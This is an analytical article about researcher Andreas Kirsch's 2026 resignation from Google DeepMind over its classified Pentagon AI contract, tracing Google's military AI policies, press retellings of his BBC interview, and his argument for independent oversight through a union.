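# Andreas Kirsch's resignation from Google DeepMind over Pentagon AI deals

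## Who Andreas Kirsch is and what Google agreed with the Pentagon

Andreas Kirsch is a machine learning researcher who resigned in October 2026 from Google DeepMind, the London laboratory that builds Google's Gemini AI models. That April, Google had agreed to let the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, use its models for classified work. Kirsch told the BBC that the company lacked the meaningful oversight needed to supply AI safely and responsibly for military and classified work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

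### Career and research

Kirsch comes from Romania, grew up in southern Germany and earned degrees in computer science and mathematics at the Technical University of Munich. Most of the dates below come from the CV he posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. He joined Google in Zurich as a software engineer in July 2013 and moved to DeepMind as a research engineer in October 2016. There he worked mainly on speeding up TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks. He left in August 2017 and spent the first half of 2018 as a resident fellow at Newspeak House in London, working on a series of events about AI and politics.

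In October 2018 he began a doctorate at Oxford under the machine learning researcher Yarin Gal, which he finished in 2023. Gal's research group, OATML, still has a profile page, *Andreas Kirsch*, that lists "ethics and safety in AI" among his interests. He then worked for a year at Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and returned to Google DeepMind as a research scientist in September 2024. He resigned about two years later, after roughly six years at Google across three jobs.

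His main research field is active learning, which means choosing which data people should label when labels are expensive. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) showed that a common method picked near-duplicates because it scored each example separately. Its new method scored whole batches together and reached 95% accuracy on a standard set of handwritten digits with 200 labelled examples, while the older method needed 250.

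Nothing in Kirsch's career suggests that he was involved in the Pentagon contract or its negotiation. He can speak with some authority about how a senior researcher saw the lab from inside, but with much less about clauses that Google's lawyers drafted. His first job at DeepMind is relevant, though, because it began only two years after Google bought the lab on terms that reportedly ruled out all military work.

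### Google's policy on military AI, 2014 to 2025

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders required that their AI technology never be used for military or surveillance purposes, according to The Verge Today's *Google deepmind staff call for end to military contracts*. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who left Google DeepMind over the Pentagon deal, described the terms of the acquisition agreement in Transformer, citing Demis Hassabis, the lab's co-founder and chief executive. These accounts are decent evidence that the founders asked for a ban and believed they had one, but they don't establish how long it bound Google or who could waive it.

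Google first published comparable rules for the whole company in 2018, under pressure from its staff. The company had been developing AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon under a programme called Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the next month. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* puts the number of signatures at more than 4,000. Google said it would not renew the contract, and on 7 June Pichai announced a set of AI Principles.

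Google's original *AI Principles* set out "specific application areas we will not pursue". These included weapons and other technology meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", according to the announcement quoted in *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (AFP, 2018). The principles did not rule out military work as such, and Pichai said in the same announcement that Google would keep working with governments and armed forces in fields such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. For technologies with both harmful and harmless uses, Google promised to weigh factors including the likely main use, the scale of the impact, and whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something to order.

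That left room for dispute, and DeepMind staff raised objections in 2024. They were mainly worried about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes its terms. In an internal letter, the staff asked the lab's leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, cut off any military users of DeepMind technology, and set up a new body to keep such users out. Three months later Google had done none of this, Time reported. Google said that Israeli ministries were using its ordinary commercial cloud, and that Nimbus was not meant for secret or military tasks "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". It could not have said the same about its work for the Pentagon two years later.

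Google dropped the list of forbidden areas in February 2025. The list had covered weapons, as well as technologies "that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" (Jersey Evening Post, *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons*, 2025). Google replaced it with a section on "responsible development and deployment", which promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that the technology had "evolved rapidly" since the principles were introduced in 2018. They also pointed to global competition in AI and called for companies and governments to cooperate on national security. Google's *Responsible AI*, the post with the new principles, presented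 the change as part of a regular review of the company's policies.

Under the 2018 list, anyone who knew what a contract was for could tell whether it broke the rule, at least in clear cases like weapons. The surveillance pledge was vaguer, since somebody had to decide which norms counted as internationally accepted. Under the 2025 text, whether oversight is "appropriate" is always a matter of judgement, and people who work for Google make that judgement. Much of what Kirsch later said about governance concerns those people and who can check their decisions.

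### The classified agreement

By 2026 Google had spent years rebuilding its military business. It had won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and deployed Gemini to 3 million Pentagon personnel, according to The Next Web. That number presumably counts everyone with access, because the Pentagon said 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its unclassified AI platform, by May 2026. Google Cloud said in May 2025 that it was authorised to handle secret Pentagon data on its Distributed Cloud and on an air-gapped appliance, a machine with no connection to outside networks, including Google's. It also said customers could run Gemini on secret and top-secret systems. So Google could supply Gemini for classified use almost a year before the dispute of April 2026, but the terms were not yet settled.

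A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a rival AI company, had made those terms urgent. Anthropic's model Claude was already running on classified networks as part of a toolkit from the defence contractor Palantir that still has Maven in its name. Anthropic asked the Pentagon not to use its technology for mass surveillance in the United States or for automated warfare. The Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", Anthropic sued, and Google became one of several companies competing to replace it, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026).

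On Monday 27 April, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified military AI work. They came from Google DeepMind, the cloud division and elsewhere, and more than 20 were directors, senior directors or vice presidents. The organisers gave the count of more than 600, while The Next Web reported more than 580; both counts are from the first day. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the letter: "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power". The employees added that the systems make mistakes.

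The employees objected to the secrecy of the work more than to any particular use. "Classified workloads are by definition opaque," one organiser told AFP, so staff would have no way of knowing whether the military was using their tools to profile individuals or target civilians. According to the organisers, Google had proposed contract language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, while the Pentagon wanted wording that covered all lawful uses. The employees thought Google's language would fail even if the Pentagon accepted it. They argued that Pentagon policy forbids outsiders to impose controls on its AI systems, so Google would have no technical means to enforce the terms. Another organiser said they wanted the company to reject classified work entirely "for now". The signatories were responding to a draft during the negotiations,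 so their argument about enforcement needs to be checked against the terms Google eventually accepted.

On 28 April The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google had signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Kirsch was among the employees who objected publicly that day. Google would have struggled to reconcile such a broad contract with the 2018 list if the list had still been in force, because much of what an army lawfully does is make and use weapons.

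The Pentagon confirmed on 1 May that it had an agreement with Google but did not disclose its terms. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as companies that would deploy their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". It said the effort would serve warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations. The networks are Impact Level 6, which handles secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon added Oracle a few hours after first publishing the release, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). A Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still finalising details. The department gave no start date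 or prices. It also published no limits on use beyond lawfulness, so everything the public knows about restrictions in Google's contract comes from the press and Google.

The length of the list helps explain why the 2026 protest did not make Google back off, as the 2018 protest had. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that the employees' leverage now appeared limited. The letter had far fewer signatures than the Maven petition. The Pentagon had also deliberately chosen several suppliers. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said on the day of the announcement that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". With seven other suppliers on the list, the Pentagon would probably have lost only one model among several if Google had refused, while Google would have lost a customer.

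### Timeline, April to November 2026

Some of these dates are those of the first press report, where the day of the event itself is unclear.

- 27 April: More than 600 Google employees ask Pichai to refuse classified military work.
- 28 April: The Information reports the classified agreement.
- 1 May: The Pentagon names eight companies, Google among them, that will supply AI for its classified networks.
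- 5 May: Google DeepMind staff in Britain launch a bid to unionise. It would be the first union at a leading AI lab, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.
- 12 June: The press reports that René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of Google's Android system, has resigned over the Pentagon contracts. TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* takes its title from Mayrhofer's letter to colleagues.
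- 15 July: Turner's resignation appears in a database of AI incidents, as the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). The summary is machine-written, and Turner had left earlier.
- 5 August: Turner adds a note to the essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026): Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, has also left the company, "honoring his pledge".
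- October, before the 24th: Kirsch resigns.
- 20 October: Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, has her last day after three years there. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports it the next day.
- 6 November: Breese reports that Google has reversed its position on gagging former staff, after a challenge by Liguori.

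## What Kirsch said on resigning and how it was reported

Kirsch explained his resignation to the BBC, which included his remarks in a longer report on Google staff leaving over the company's military contracts. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"; 王, 2026), Wang Zhicheng's Chinese retelling for the news site Guancha, dates the BBC report to 21 October 2026. Slashdot, a technology site whose readers submit and discuss news from other outlets, published a long English extract in *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

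### The resignation

The BBC wrote that Kirsch had resigned "earlier this month", which puts the resignation between 1 and 21 October, but the exact day is not public. It is unclear whether "resigned" means the day he gave notice or his last day at work, and some of the people the BBC interviewed were still in the process of leaving. Kirsch does not seem to have published a resignation letter, and neither the BBC extract nor the Chinese retelling mentions a new employer.

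Liguori's departure in the same month is much better documented. She gave the date of her last day herself, according to EconoTimes. Biddle interviewed her several times by phone and text for a profile in The Intercept, an American news site, and quotes the letter she sent to colleagues. The profile ran on the same day as the BBC report. The BBC also spoke to her, in a conversation it described as exclusive. The BBC interview with Kirsch is the only source for his departure, and the other outlets that reported it relied on that interview.

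The BBC interview is good evidence that Kirsch resigned, because the BBC named him and quoted him directly, and he had publicly objected to the Pentagon deal as early as April. It is weaker evidence of his reasons, because readers have only the quotes the BBC chose, without the questions he was answering or anything he may have said about how he reached his conclusions.

### What he told the BBC

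Kirsch's published remarks come to 57 words, in two passages. 王's Chinese article translates both and quotes nothing else from him, even though it covers parts of the BBC report that Slashdot cut, so the BBC probably printed nothing more from him. The remarks contain four separate claims, and each would need different evidence to confirm or refute it.

Kirsch's first complaint was that governance and oversight at Google were not "sufficient or meaningful enough" for the safe use of AI in military and classified work. He alleged both that Google had too few checks and that the checks it had never changed a decision. His published remarks give no example of either problem, such as a contract that a review wrongly approved or a committee that managers overruled. He explained more of what he meant by governance in his posts and in an essay from before he left. To test his claim, an outsider would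 have to know who at Google reviews military contracts and whether those people can refuse them.

He also said that this governance was inadequate "to develop artificial superintelligence safely in the future". Artificial superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. No contract clause could settle this claim, because it depends on how the technology develops and how much oversight such a system would need. The claim does affect how to read the resignation, because this objection would have stood even if Google had cancelled its Pentagon contract before he left.

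Biddle contrasts Liguori, who left over what Google was already doing, with a wave of researchers who had quit other AI jobs for fear that the technology might one day turn against humanity. Kirsch fits neither group because he objected to a present contract and to a future technology, and he blamed the same weakness for both.

His other two claims are about the Pentagon alone. Google, he said, "seems to have no right to control or veto" what the Pentagon does with its models. He added that the company seems to have "limited visibility" of their deployment. The BBC reported both claims in one sentence, but either could be true without the other. A supplier might receive detailed logs of everything a customer does but have no power to stop it, or have a formal veto but no way of knowing when to use it. The second case could be nearly as bad for Google as having no veto, since a company can't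 object to a use it never learns about.

The word "veto" is also ambiguous. Kirsch may have meant that Google cannot stop a particular operation, or that it has no say over any category of use. The first reading is easier to defend, because the BBC reported that the contract restricts some categories. It is also more natural, because a veto normally means the power to block a specific decision.

Kirsch used "seems" for both of these claims. Someone who had read the contract could normally say outright whether it gave Google a veto, so he probably had not read it and was relying on press reports, what managers had told staff, or both. He might instead have seen confidential terms and chosen vague words to avoid disclosing them. Google employees also told the BBC that their contracts forbid them to criticise the company in public, which would be another reason for caution. Still, Kirsch did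 not claim inside knowledge of the deal in his published remarks, so his claims about control and visibility are best treated as an informed person's inference, to be checked against the reported terms.

The hedge means something slightly different for each claim. Whether Google has a veto depends on the wording of a contract that few people have seen. What Google can see depends partly on how it installs and maintains its software on the Pentagon's networks, which an engineer could know without reading the contract. But Kirsch did not say that he had worked on such an installation or had spoken to anyone who had.

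Kirsch was less guarded about governance. The BBC introduced that judgement with "he believes", but the words it quoted from him do not include "seems". This roughly fits his position, since a research scientist with about six years at Google has some direct experience of how the company makes decisions and answers internal objections, but Kirsch has no reported experience of how it negotiates with the Pentagon.

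### Google's reply

A Google spokesperson told the BBC, in a statement Slashdot quotes in full, that Google works with public sector organisations around the world. The spokesperson said it follows "a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts", which includes compliance with its acceptable use policies and AI Principles. The spokesperson added that Google has "dedicated channels" through which employees can safely raise any concern, from business ethics to misconduct, and strict workplace policies to prevent retaliation of any kind.

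The spokesperson said that Google applies its review process consistently, which only partly answers Kirsch's claim that governance is too weak for military and classified work. Kirsch had said that the oversight was not sufficient or meaningful, without denying that a process existed, and a consistent process could still approve every contract. The spokesperson did not say who carries out the reviews, whether anyone outside the company sees them, or whether Google has ever turned down a military contract because of one.

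The scope of the promise of compliance is also unclear. It could mean that Google checks a proposed contract against its policies before signing, or that Google makes sure the customer follows those policies afterwards. The second meaning would contradict Kirsch much more directly, because Google would then need some way of seeing what the Pentagon does. "Reviewing and entering" suggests the first, weaker meaning, since a company does both before the work begins.

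Google did not respond to Kirsch's other claims. The spokesperson did not say that the company could veto a use of its models or see how the Pentagon was deploying them, and did not mention superintelligence. In the sentence about channels and retaliation, the spokesperson was responding to other employees, who had told the BBC that they were scared to speak out.

This silence is weak evidence. The spokesperson was responding to several critics, whose complaints covered Israeli as well as American contracts, and the reply doesn't mention the Pentagon or classified work. A company with a classified contract may also be unable to discuss its terms, even when they would help its case. But Google could have said, without revealing any secrets, that it keeps some control over how customers use its models, and the reply the BBC printed doesn't include such a statement.

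### How other outlets retold the interview

The BBC built its report around Liguori. In Slashdot's extract, she opens the story and returns later to describe the limits on what she may say, while Kirsch has one short paragraph in the middle. That was reasonable for a news story, because Liguori had resigned that week and was speaking in defiance of her contract. Kirsch's paragraph follows a remark by several tech workers that this year's military deals greatly widen what the Pentagon can do with the technology, and his criticism of Google's control and visibility supports their point.

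Outlets that worked from the BBC report then made their own cuts. The table compares three of them.

| | Slashdot | 王 (Guancha) | EconoTimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 October | 22 October | 24 October |
| Governance too weak for military and classified use | Yes, in Kirsch's words | Yes, in translation | Yes, in paraphrase |
| Governance too weak for superintelligence | Yes | Yes | No |
| No right to control or veto | Yes | Yes | No |
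| Limited visibility | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limits on use in the contract | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google's reply | Full | Nearly full | Shortened |
| Remarks by anonymous current staff | Yes | No | No |

The most serious omission in Slashdot's version is the contract terms, which 王 sets out directly after Kirsch's remark about visibility and which the extract replaces with an ellipsis. The terms rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Someone who read only Slashdot would learn that Google seems to have no veto, but not that the contract reportedly restricts two kinds of use. The restrictions are the obvious thing to weigh against what Kirsch said, though they don't refute him, because a customer's promise about its behavior is different from a supplier's right to stop it.

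EconoTimes did nearly the reverse. It gave Kirsch equal billing with Liguori by opening with "Two researchers' departures", but reported the least of what he had said. It kept only his general judgement about military and classified governance and left out his claims about veto and visibility, which are the easiest to check against a contract. Because it also omitted his remark about superintelligence, he seems to object only to military work.

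In other respects EconoTimes was the most careful of the three. It distinguished The Information's reporting on the contract from the BBC's, and added that the restriction on autonomous weapons covers the selection of targets. It also mentioned the Pentagon's 1 May announcement and Google Cloud's earlier authorisation to handle secret military data alongside the resignations. Its summary of Google's reply includes the contract reviews and the channels for raising concerns but omits the policy against retaliation.

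The Chinese version gives the fullest account of Kirsch. 王 keeps all four claims and translates "seems" both times, which preserves the hedge. In Slashdot's extract Kirsch resigned "over his concerns", but in the Chinese text he resigned over "similar" concerns, just after a passage on Liguori and other staff. That wording could suggest he shared Liguori's objection to Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. Kirsch's quoted remarks don't mention Israel, and he criticised how Google governs military work without saying that it should do none.

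Google's reply also appears in a different place in each report. 王 puts it near the top, straight after Liguori's statement that she felt ashamed to work at Google and long before Kirsch appears, so it reads as an answer to her. Slashdot puts it at the very end, where it reads as an answer to everyone, including Kirsch. The Chinese version of the reply omits only a phrase about the kinds of concern that staff can raise, and neither version addresses Kirsch's points better than the other. But because of the placement, a Slashdot reader could easily think that Google had dealt with them.

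The Chinese article also includes background that Slashdot left out. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, had promised an "AI-first" fighting force, and critics doubted that the technology was reliable enough for war without more testing, stronger safeguards and human supervision.

וולמן (2026) covered the story for the Israeli news site ynet in *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה* ("Google deepens its ties with the military, and its AI researchers leave in protest"). The article opens with a group of DeepMind employees rather than an individual. In the subheading, the group says there is insufficient oversight of how the systems are used, which is close to what Kirsch told the BBC. The article also reports that staff consider current AI models too unsafe for military use. Kirsch spoke to the BBC about Google's oversight and did not say there that the models themselves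 were unreliable.

וולמן gave Project Nimbus more space than the other retellings did, as one would expect from an Israeli outlet. The article dated the contract to 2024 instead of 2021, apparently by mistake.

This coverage doesn't show how many people left. The BBC said it had spoken to "several tech workers" who had resigned or were in the process of leaving, but EconoTimes noted that the BBC gave no total. Slashdot's extract names only two, Liguori and Kirsch. One anonymous member of staff told the BBC that "a lot of people" who felt strongly about the lab's change of ethical position had gone. Another thought that many more could follow, though younger recruits might take their places. These were impressions, and neither person gave a number. More than two people left, since Turner and Mayrhofer had resigned over Google's military work earlier in the year.

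By November, press coverage had shifted to the employment contracts. On 3 November, the Washington Post reported on clauses that forbid staff to criticise Google, after examining one contract and interviewing two DeepMind employees. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), a summary of that report, traces the dispute's momentum to Liguori's departure and her BBC interview, and does not mention Kirsch.

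## What Kirsch argued while he still worked there

Kirsch began publicly criticising the Pentagon deal almost six months before the BBC quoted him. From April to July 2026, he posted about it on X under his own name while still working at Google. At first he wrote about his shame over the contract. By the end of June he was arguing that Google DeepMind had no reliable way to prevent such a contract and that its employees should demand independent oversight.

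### 28 April: the contract

Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Employees had sent their letter to Pichai the same day. Staff learned of the deal from news stories they shared in group chats, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. The nearest thing to an announcement was a note in Monday's internal newsletter from Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs. Walker supported what he called a consensus on the lawful use of AI but did not mention a deal.

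On 28 April, Kirsch wrote on X that the deal was shameful. He said the contract contained "some meaningless weasel words to allow for PR spin", and that readers should feel insulted by it, as he did. He felt sorry for Google's communications staff because he thought no excuse could explain the deal away. He said it violated Google's old motto, "don't be evil", "quite clearly on many levels". He was "incredibly ashamed right now" to be a senior research scientist at the lab, and wondered how he was supposed to do his work that day.

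According to IBTimes UK, Kirsch made similar remarks to Business Insider, saying he was "speechless" that Google had signed a deal to use its models for classified tasks. IBTimes UK also cites Business Insider for the words "incredibly ashamed", whereas Transformer took them from a post, so the two reports may partly describe the same statement.

The remark about weasel words was the one that outsiders could check, and at least one lawyer agreed with its substance. The contract says that Google's models "should not be used for" two purposes, mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons, without adequate human supervision. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, argued in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation, so such a use would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract. "Meaningless"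 is still slightly too strong, because a written statement of what a product is not for gives employees and journalists something to cite against both parties if they hear about a violation, which they probably wouldn't on a classified network.

The contract also says it does not confer "any right to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Kirsch used almost the same phrase to the BBC in October. Transformer had printed the clause on 30 April in the same article as his posts, so he could have made that claim without seeing the contract.

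In April, Kirsch was angry about what Google had agreed to and the wording it used to defend the agreement, but neither outlet quotes him proposing a remedy. One detail in the Transformer article does anticipate his later argument. A DeepMind researcher told the outlet that senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands, and had urged employees to trust the leadership to make the right decision. Turner gives much the same account under his own name in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Because the researcher was anonymous, the two accounts may not be independent.

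### June: where to work

On 8 June Kirsch urged strong researchers to join Anthropic, citing its governance. This was unusual for a Google employee, because Anthropic competes directly with Google for researchers. It also differed from the criticism in April, because Kirsch was now telling people to choose an employer by how it makes decisions. A researcher who objected only to the classified agreement could have recommended any lab that had not signed one.

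Anthropic was the obvious example because it had refused similar terms in February. Readers commenting on *Why I Left Google DeepMind* drew the same contrast. One wrote that pressure had won at Google DeepMind and ethics at Anthropic. Another attributed the difference to Anthropic's legal structure, in which a small group of independent trustees has the final say.

The refusal alone doesn't prove that explanation. Anthropic's executives may have refused because of their own convictions, in which case its staff were relying on trust just as Google's were, and happened to trust people who refused. To show that the trustees mattered, Kirsch would need a case where the executives wanted to sign and the trustees prevented it, or good evidence that the executives refused because they expected the trustees to stop them. A third commenter on Turner's essay found Anthropic's stand extremely surprising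 and wondered whether other companies could replicate what produced it. They can't copy Anthropic's structure with any confidence until they know that it caused the refusal.

Transformer notes that Anthropic had also done military work, including on Project Maven after Google left. This would be a serious objection if Kirsch had argued that AI labs should refuse all military work. It matters less to an argument about governance, because Anthropic was at least prepared to defend its two limits when a customer objected.

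The advice also had a drawback for Google DeepMind, because if the researchers who care most about governance leave, the lab loses the people most likely to demand better governance from inside. Three weeks later, Kirsch was asking employees to make such demands. The two positions are compatible if the possibility of leaving makes managers listen to those who stay, but that only works while enough of them stay. Kirsch stayed for about four months after the June post.

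In April Kirsch had wondered how he was supposed to work that day. On 19 June he wrote about no longer being able to ignore consequences, now treating the problem as a lasting one. A researcher at the lab would struggle to solve it by changing projects, because Google DeepMind builds the same family of models for everyone, and improvements to Gemini may reach the Pentagon too.

### 30 June: the essay

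Kirsch published his general argument on 30 June, as an article on X. In outline it runs as follows:

1. Google DeepMind relied on a culture of safety and on trust in particular people, in place of checks that someone could enforce.
2. The Pentagon deal put that reliance to the test.
3. The reliance failed.
4. Employees should therefore demand independent oversight, and winning recognition for a union is the most realistic way to get it.

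The argument depends on the difference between trusting a manager to make good decisions and having an enforceable check, which gives somebody else the power to stop a bad one. Kirsch used "governance" to mean enforceable checks, together with enough transparency for outsiders to see whether they work. A lab full of conscientious people could still lack governance in this sense, so his complaint doesn't require anyone at Google DeepMind to be dishonest or careless.

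### Whether the lab relied on trust

The best evidence that it did comes from Hassabis. In Transformer, Turner quotes what Hassabis told his biographer about the sale to Google. Hassabis first wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning without depending on anyone's good intentions. He later decided to focus on "creating real trust" instead, and wanted to help decide safety issues when they arose. Turner opposed the deal and chose the quotations to criticise Hassabis, but Hassabis was describing his own strategy, and his description closely fits Kirsch's account.

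Google also had written AI Principles and a process for reviewing contracts, so the lab never relied on trust alone. But Google could rewrite those principles, as it did in 2025. Employees still had to trust management not to change them when they became inconvenient. Kirsch's first premise is sound if "enforceable" means enforceable by someone other than Google's management.

### What one contract can prove

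Turner's account gives some idea of how the trusted people handled the deal. Before Google signed, Turner wrote an oversight proposal that experts in military and surveillance law praised, and sent it to Hassabis. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who did nothing with it until the company had a deal, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Meanwhile, more than 100 employees had asked Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, to refuse any military contract that crossed basic red lines on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dean had seemed sympathetic, having written on X in February that mass surveillance violates the US constitution's Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Transformer found that he said nothing in public when the news of the contract broke.

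The private discussions are not public. Hassabis and Dean may have opposed the terms and lost, or decided the terms were acceptable. They may also have pushed for the sentence about surveillance and weapons and considered it a partial success. These possibilities reflect very differently on the two men, but the practical result was the same for employees who had relied on them, because staff had no further step to take once the leaders had failed to stop the deal or chosen not to. This part of Kirsch's argument holds up well whatever the leaders privately thought.

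Judging the whole approach from one failure is harder. Google did sometimes decide internally against military work. Around the time of the classified agreement, it withdrew from a $100 million competition to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. This case counts against Kirsch's claim if he means that trust and internal review never restrain Google.

A single case is much better evidence for the more modest claim that trust fails when the pressure is high. People want safeguards mainly for when a powerful customer insists and refusing would be expensive. The Pentagon deal was such a case, whereas a competition that Google could quietly leave was probably an easier one. Employees can learn more from one failure under those conditions than from several successes on minor contracts. They still can't tell from it how often the approach would fail, or whether the leaders might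 learn from it.

OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same permitted range of uses earlier in the year, so Google's decision to sign was fairly ordinary for the industry and may have had little to do with anything specific to DeepMind. But OpenAI wrote that it had kept full control over its "Safety Stack", the technical safeguards around its models, and The Decoder judged that Google's agreement appeared to give the Pentagon more latitude. Turner also thought Google's restrictions were weaker than OpenAI's. If The Decoder and Turner were right, a company under similar pressure could get better terms, and Google's leaders either did not ask for them or did not insist. The comparison supports Kirsch's view that the people staff trusted got a poor result. It can't show that a lack of independent oversight was the reason, because the companies also differ in their finances, leaders and relations with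 the government.

### Whether outside oversight could have stopped the deal

An outside body that could only give advice would probably have changed nothing. Turner's proposal was close to a test of this. Independent experts approved of it and it reached the lab's chief executive, but Google signed without adopting it. Oversight would have needed the power to delay or block a contract, which is much more than most companies give an ethics board.

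A body with a veto could have stopped Google from signing if its members had disagreed with Google's managers about the terms. Google told Bloomberg that it had amended its contract with the Pentagon, so a board that reviewed only new contracts might never have seen the change. The members would also have needed to read the classified terms, or at least a reliable account of them, and to have notice before Google signed. The staff letter and the signature came on the same day, and employees were still learning about the deal from the press the next day.

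Kirsch's demand only makes sense for this deal if the overseer answers to neither Google nor the Pentagon. In July 2026 Hassabis called for a Frontier AI Standards Body to govern the companies that build the most advanced models, as *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* describes. He compared it to FINRA, which supervises US stockbrokers, and wanted it to sit within the US government. Such a body would be outside Google and might be a real check on how the company trains and releases its models, but it is doubtful that it would be a check on a military contract, because it would belong to the same government that wanted the contract.

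The Pentagon had other suppliers, so even a successful veto would only have kept Google's own technology and staff out of classified work, though those staff could still reasonably want that.

### Why a union might succeed or fail

Kirsch's last point was that Google's management had no obvious reason to create a body that could overrule it, so employees needed some way to force it to. By then DeepMind staff in Britain had begun campaigning for union recognition. A researcher at the lab told Fortune (2026) that a union could restore leverage if it won "a seat at the table", whether in the ethics review, in decisions about deployment or on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

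Hassabis had also wanted a seat at the table, and he had one when Google signed the deal. The seat the union wants would be an improvement only if its representative had protection and power that Hassabis lacked or did not use. A representative who answers to the members is hard to sway with a promotion or a private assurance, and the members can replace one who is swayed. But if the representative has only one vote among many, management can hear their objections and proceed anyway.

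The same researcher said that employee pressure had never been very direct, and that it had consisted of pointing out a problem and making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth. A union could exert pressure in ways that an open letter can't. It can organise a collective refusal to work, it continues to exist after the news coverage ends, and its members are harder to dismiss one at a time. Google fired more than two dozen employees after the 2024 protests over Project Nimbus, so protection against dismissal is a considerable part of a union's appeal.

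British law is a serious obstacle to the rest of the plan. A union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure gains the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over which customers the employer serves. Google would have to give the union a role in ethics reviews voluntarily or under the threat of disruption. Recognition in Britain would also leave out Google's American employees, although Google signed the contract as a whole company and can move work between countries.

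Conditions were also worse than during the Maven protest in 2018. Current and former employees told Fortune that cost-cutting, spending on AI and layoffs across the industry had weakened their bargaining power. Google had also made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and the internal social network after Maven, according to a source in an earlier Fortune report (2026). The letter against classified work had only about a thousand signatures by early May.

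Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* is more hopeful about the present, and calls AI workers a "rare bulwark" against authoritarian government. But if their power is about to decline, as the title suggests, they have a reason to convert it quickly into formal rights, because a right to block contracts could outlast the bargaining strength that won it. This is probably the best argument for Kirsch's choice of a union, though it doesn't make the union likely to succeed. "Most realistic" is a comparison with the alternatives in June, which were more letters, after Google had ignored earlier ones, or private appeals like those Turner had already made.

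A union is also not an independent overseer, because it represents its members, and a majority of them could decide that a lucrative military contract is fine. Kirsch's argument allows for this, since he presented union recognition as a route to oversight, but someone would still have to design the overseer after the union was recognized.

### July: the ban of 2014

In mid-July Kirsch posted a thread on the military ban that DeepMind's leaders had sought when they sold the lab to Google in 2014. Others also returned to the subject that month. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* called the Pentagon deal "a cautionary tale", because Hassabis had sold the lab on condition that nothing like it would happen.

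The history extends Kirsch's argument back twelve years, but it also raises a difficulty for him. A condition of sale is much closer to the "trustless" safety that Hassabis first wanted than to a safety culture, yet it evidently did not prevent the Pentagon deal. Someone could conclude that written commitments fail as easily as personal trust, and that Kirsch was recommending a remedy that had already been tried.

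The difficulty is smaller if nobody independent could enforce the ban. The founders who asked for it went to work for Google, which had promised it, so they would have had to act against their own employer to enforce it. Employees who joined later were not parties to the sale. For the ban to last, someone outside Google needed both the right and a reason to insist on it.

In April, Kirsch's objections were to one contract, and Google might have answered most of them by changing "should not" to "shall not" and keeping control of the safeguards. Those changes would not have answered the objections in his later essay, because the same managers could have given those terms away in the next negotiation.

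## What the reported contract lets Google control and see

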